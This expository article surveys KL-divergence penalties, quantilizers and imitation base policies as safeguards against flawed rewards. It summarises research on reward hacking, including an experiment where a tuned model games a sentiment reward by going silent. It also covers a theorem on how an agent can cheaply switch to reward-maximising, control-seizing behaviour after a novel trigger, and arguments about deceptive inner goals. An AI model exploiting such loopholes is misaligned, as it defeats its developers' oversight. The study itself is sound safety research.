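If a reward may contain errors, a developer can limit how far training moves an agent away from a policy people already trust. Suppose nurses have steered the hospital robot by remote control for years and never driven it into the MRI room. An engineer could reward a new policy for fast deliveries but penalize it for departing from the nurses' habits. If the penalty keeps the two policies close enough, the robot should rarely do things the nurses almost never do, including dangerous things the engineer hasn't thought of.

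### KL divergence

The usual measure of departure is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new policy π and a trusted policy τ, it is

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/τ(a)]

where the sum runs over all actions a, or over whole sequences of actions. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the nurses use the service elevator for 1 percent of deliveries and the new policy uses it for half of them. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. If the nurses used the elevator only once in a million deliveries, the divergence would be about 9 bits. If they never used it, the divergence would be infinite, so any finite limit rules out actions the trusted policy never takes.

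KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. If the nurses never use the elevator and the robot uses it 1 percent of the time, KL(robot‖nurses) is infinite, but KL(nurses‖robot) is about 0.015 bits.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule with a simpler guarantee, the quantilizer, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. With q = 0.1, an accident that had a one-in-a-million chance therefore has at most a one-in-100,000 chance, and the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted policy. Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee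 of this kind.

A limit on KL divergence constrains rare events much less tightly than quantilization does, because it restricts only an average. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most 3.3 bits from its trusted policy. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the chance of an accident from one in a million to about 20 percent.

MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten decisions in a row and picks from the top tenth each time, a particular sequence can become 10 billion times as likely as under the trusted policy. Taylor's guarantee also assumes that the reward overlooks harms but not unlimited benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that if the reward can overlook both, only plain imitation has a guarantee. The trusted policy may then look acceptable on average because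 a few enormous benefits offset enormous harms.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using neural networks that imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flawed reward in all three, and the quantilizers did better. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey points out that the networks saw only samples of the demonstrators' behavior and copied it imperfectly, while the guarantee assumes exact access to the trusted policy.

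### The penalty in language-model training

Developers who train a language model on human feedback often start with a model that has learned to predict text, and use it as the base policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective gives each text x a probability proportional to

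π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward. Suppose the base policy gives a reply a 1 percent chance, and the reply earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With β at 1, the reply's probability rises to 2.7 percent, and with β at 0.1 it rises to 99.6 percent. If the base policy gave the reply no chance at all, its probability would stay at zero for any β.

Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues interpret the penalty as a form of Bayesian inference, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. This interpretation explains why the tuned model stays fluent and varied, but it doesn't show that staying close to the base policy is safe.

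### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

The penalty compares the tuned model with a prediction of the people who wrote the training text, rather than with the people themselves. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this substitution can remove most of the protection, even if those people would never do some terrible thing.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training a predictor reduces KL(people‖predictor), and the penalty limits KL(tuned model‖predictor). Neither limits KL(tuned model‖people), the divergence that matters for safety. Suppose the nurses never enter the MRI room, but an imitation trained on too little data to rule this out gives it a 0.5 percent chance. KL(nurses‖imitation) is only 0.007 bits. A robot that copies the imitation exactly incurs no penalty, yet KL(robot‖nurses) is infinite.

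The main theorem is about an ideal imitator, which predicts people's actions by Bayesian inference with the universal prior. The argument involves an event E that has never happened before and that a short program can recognize.

Adding an instruction to any program that the imitator uses to predict people can produce an altered program that stops predicting people once E has happened and acts to maximize the reward instead. If the instruction adds n bits, the altered program starts with at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the original. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, like the true environment and its twin in the proof about the pessimistic agent, so earlier data can't change the ratio of their weights. When E first happens, the altered programs together hold at least 2⁻ⁿ of the imitator's total weight.

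The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it. The ratio inside the logarithm is then at most 2ⁿ, so its base-2 logarithm is at most n, and so is the average. This means the total penalty for switching to the reward-maximizing policy is at most n bits, however long the agent acts. If n is 20, the altered programs might have only about a millionth of the weight, but the agent can follow them forever for a total penalty of at most 20 bits.

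In nats, the limit is about 0.69n. The theorem as printed divides n by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a limit of about 1.44n. This limit is still valid, but it is looser than the one the proof gives.

The n bits have to cover the code for recognizing E, calculating the reward and planning, as well as a number that sets how high a value the planner looks for. Cohen and colleagues expect the planning code to be short, and the code for adding up rewards is very short. The length of the number is harder to estimate.

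The twin kept the pessimistic agent cautious, but here a similar construction makes a radical change of behavior cheap.

### Why more data barely helps

More training data rules out some events as triggers, because they have now happened. The agent then has to wait for an event with a longer description, but simple new events never run out. For example, a step counter keeps reaching new powers of two. After a trillion steps, the next one is 2⁴⁰, which a program can specify with little more than the number 40. If the number of steps is squared, to a trillion trillion, the next one is 2⁸⁰, which takes about one more bit to specify, so the penalty for switching also rises by about one bit.

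Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can imitate people closely until such an event happens, then use its whole allowance for departing from the trusted policy. Cohen and colleagues compare the result to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

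The penalty stays bounded because the imitator learns from the agent's own actions. Suppose a real teacher leaves one reply in 16 empty, independently each time. An imitator gives nearly all its weight to this hypothesis, but gives a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ to the hypothesis that the teacher will leave every reply empty from now on. The table shows the total penalty, in bits, for a policy that always gives empty replies.

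| Empty replies in a row | Divergence from the imitator | Divergence from the real teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 12 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 4,000 |

After a few empty replies, the imitator predicts more of them, so the penalty nearly stops growing. The divergence from the real teacher keeps rising because the teacher's habits haven't changed.

### The silent teacher

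Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation. The original model wrote the student's side and also served as the base policy. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

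The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to restrain the agent or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a hard limit on total divergence into the agent, set at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

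With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of the allowance early in the conversation establishing a pattern of empty replies, after which further silence used almost none. The student also answered with silence, which the scoring program rated as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more of these exchanges into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly all of its allowance trying to stay silent, but couldn't make silence certain.

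GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of conversations and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of pairs and above the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit, empty replies became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. The average penalty per token would have halved in the longer conversations, so it would have been a misleading measure of how closely the agent followed the base policy.

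Making an event certain when it had a chance of about 1 in 22,000 requires a divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps saying nothing to a student in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. From this, rather than from a direct measurement of human behavior, they infer that the agent had moved further from human behavior than from the model.

The experiment is good evidence that a real predictor can come to assign high probability to a simple pattern unlike human behavior, so that an agent can continue it with little penalty. If Mixtral had kept assigning low probability to each silence, the 20-nat budget would soon have run out. But Cohen and colleagues state that the experiment doesn't test their claim that nearly reward-maximizing policies are simple because they maximize reward. Silence was simple anyway, and probably also close to the best policy for this particular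 reward. An agent that plans how to seize control of its reward would have to do something far more complicated, and a trained network might give that far less weight than the universal prior does.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda described in 2022. The pessimistic imitator keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

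Suppose that under three plausible hypotheses, a nurse would choose the corridor with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7, and otherwise the elevator. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability it has under any hypothesis, so it chooses the corridor 70 percent of the time, chooses the elevator 10 percent of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20 percent. If the nurse never uses the elevator under one of the hypotheses, the imitator never chooses it either.

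As long as the imitator keeps the true description of the nurse among its hypotheses, it never gives an action a higher probability than the nurse does. A policy therefore diverges from the nurse no more than it diverges from the imitator, so any limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the nurse. This restores the original guarantee, though the imitator, like the pessimistic agent, may have to keep very improbable hypotheses.

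The requests become rarer, but this may take a long time. The proof shows that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. A probability that fell as t^(−0.34) would meet this condition and still produce about 14,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all make the same mistake.

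*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, studies learners that aim to keep KL(imitator‖teacher) small, rather than KL(teacher‖imitator). If KL(imitator‖teacher) is finite, the imitator assigns zero probability to anything its teacher never does, so it would avoid the MRI room. The analysis assumes a finite list of possible policies, which is far narrower than the universal prior.

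### Rare, enormous errors in the reward

Even with a perfectly trustworthy base policy, a penalty may fail to make training useful. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a reward that equals the true value of a text plus an error. They show that whether training is useful depends on how common very large errors are.

Suppose a flaw in the scoring program gives a reward of 1,000 to one text in a billion. A policy that writes such a text once in 100 replies raises its average reward by 10 and diverges from the base policy by about 0.22 bits. If another flaw gives a reward of a million to one text in 10¹⁸, writing that text once in 100,000 replies also adds 10 to the average, but the divergence is only about 0.0004 bits. If ever larger errors continue to appear at this rate, the average reward can rise without limit while the divergence falls toward zero.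 The policy then gets a very high average reward, even though it behaves almost exactly like the base policy and is no more useful.

Distributions with this many extreme values are called heavy-tailed. Errors that follow a bell curve are light-tailed, and a divergence of d nats can raise their average by at most √(2d) standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

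Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward text they found in 1 percent of replies would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only 0.026. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. They also think that reward errors in practice depend on true value, because other researchers have seen quality decline when models optimize a learned reward too far. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked.

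Capping the reward prevents these unlimited gains, but it wouldn't have prevented the silent teacher's behavior, because the rewards in that example were already between 0 and 1. The dangers also differ. With heavy tails and a tiny divergence, bad behavior stays rare and the developer mostly loses the benefit of training, whereas a moderate divergence from a base policy that is an imitation can be enough to change the agent's behavior permanently.

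### Other ways to measure departure

Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give any event. It is worse than KL divergence for this purpose because a limit of 0.01 would let the robot enter the MRI room 1 percent of the time even if the nurses never did.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π(a)/τ(a) under the new policy, minus 1. It doesn't take the logarithm of the ratio as KL divergence does, so it penalizes large ratios far more. Raising the probability of an accident from one in a million to 7 percent gives a KL divergence of about 1 bit but a chi-squared divergence of about 4,900. In the teacher example, switching permanently to empty replies would give a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000, compared with a KL divergence of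 10 bits. The penalty would be much larger but still fixed, however many empty replies followed.

A penalty can also compare the states that the new policy and the base policy reach and the actions they take there, rather than only their choices in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time than the base policy stayed close to its choices, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they can differ greatly for an agent that takes many steps.

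Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the flawed reward has a correlation of r with the true reward under the base policy. They prove that the true reward improves by at least

(1/r) × [G − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where G is the gain in the flawed reward, χ² is the chi-squared divergence over states and actions, and both gains are in standard deviations. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and G is 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.375. If G is only 0.5, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees no improvement.

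The table shows the true reward in their experiments, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on choices | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
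| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Any penalty was far better than none. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions helped most in glucose control and the tomato garden, while for the chatbot the difference between penalties was within the variation between runs. The figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

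Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation. Their guarantee is stronger, giving at least 0.46 instead of 0.375 in the same example. In five environments, their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Both guarantees need an estimate of r and require the new policy to visit only states that the base policy visits.

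### Whether imitation alone is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter say they think a system that only imitates people is much less dangerous than one trained to maximize a reward. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be imitating people very poorly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well.

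Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments for the opposite view. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler description of someone's actions than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn to act optimally. They answer that an imitator has to account for all its data, and it would be needlessly complicated to suppose that people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few special ones.

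This is consistent with the theorem about imitators, which relies on exactly that kind of hypothesis but needs it to have only a little weight. If the hypothesis has a weight of one in a million, an imitator acting alone would follow it about once in a million such occasions. Reinforcement learning can find it and make it nearly certain, with a penalty of 20 bits. An imitator can therefore be fairly safe by itself and still be a poor base policy for an agent that maximizes reward.

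Another argument, from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that an imitator might contain a goal-directed part that imitates people during training only to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's only useful contribution would be to approve the imitation each time, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler that always approves. They admit that their reply isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design.

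Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an imitator needs the ability to plan in order to predict a person who plans, and might use that ability for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan to predict someone is not the same as carrying it out. The imitator would still output what the person would do.

Cohen and Hutter's case is persuasive for a very accurate imitator of trustworthy people, but it depends on the imitator staying accurate in unfamiliar situations, where a network has the least data. It also concerns only human extinction, so an imitator could still cause lesser harms that people do cause, such as fraud. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict agents that plan over long periods and to treat imitators more leniently. A language model that begins as an imitator and then goes through reinforcement learning would need the stricter rules if that training teaches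 it to plan far ahead.
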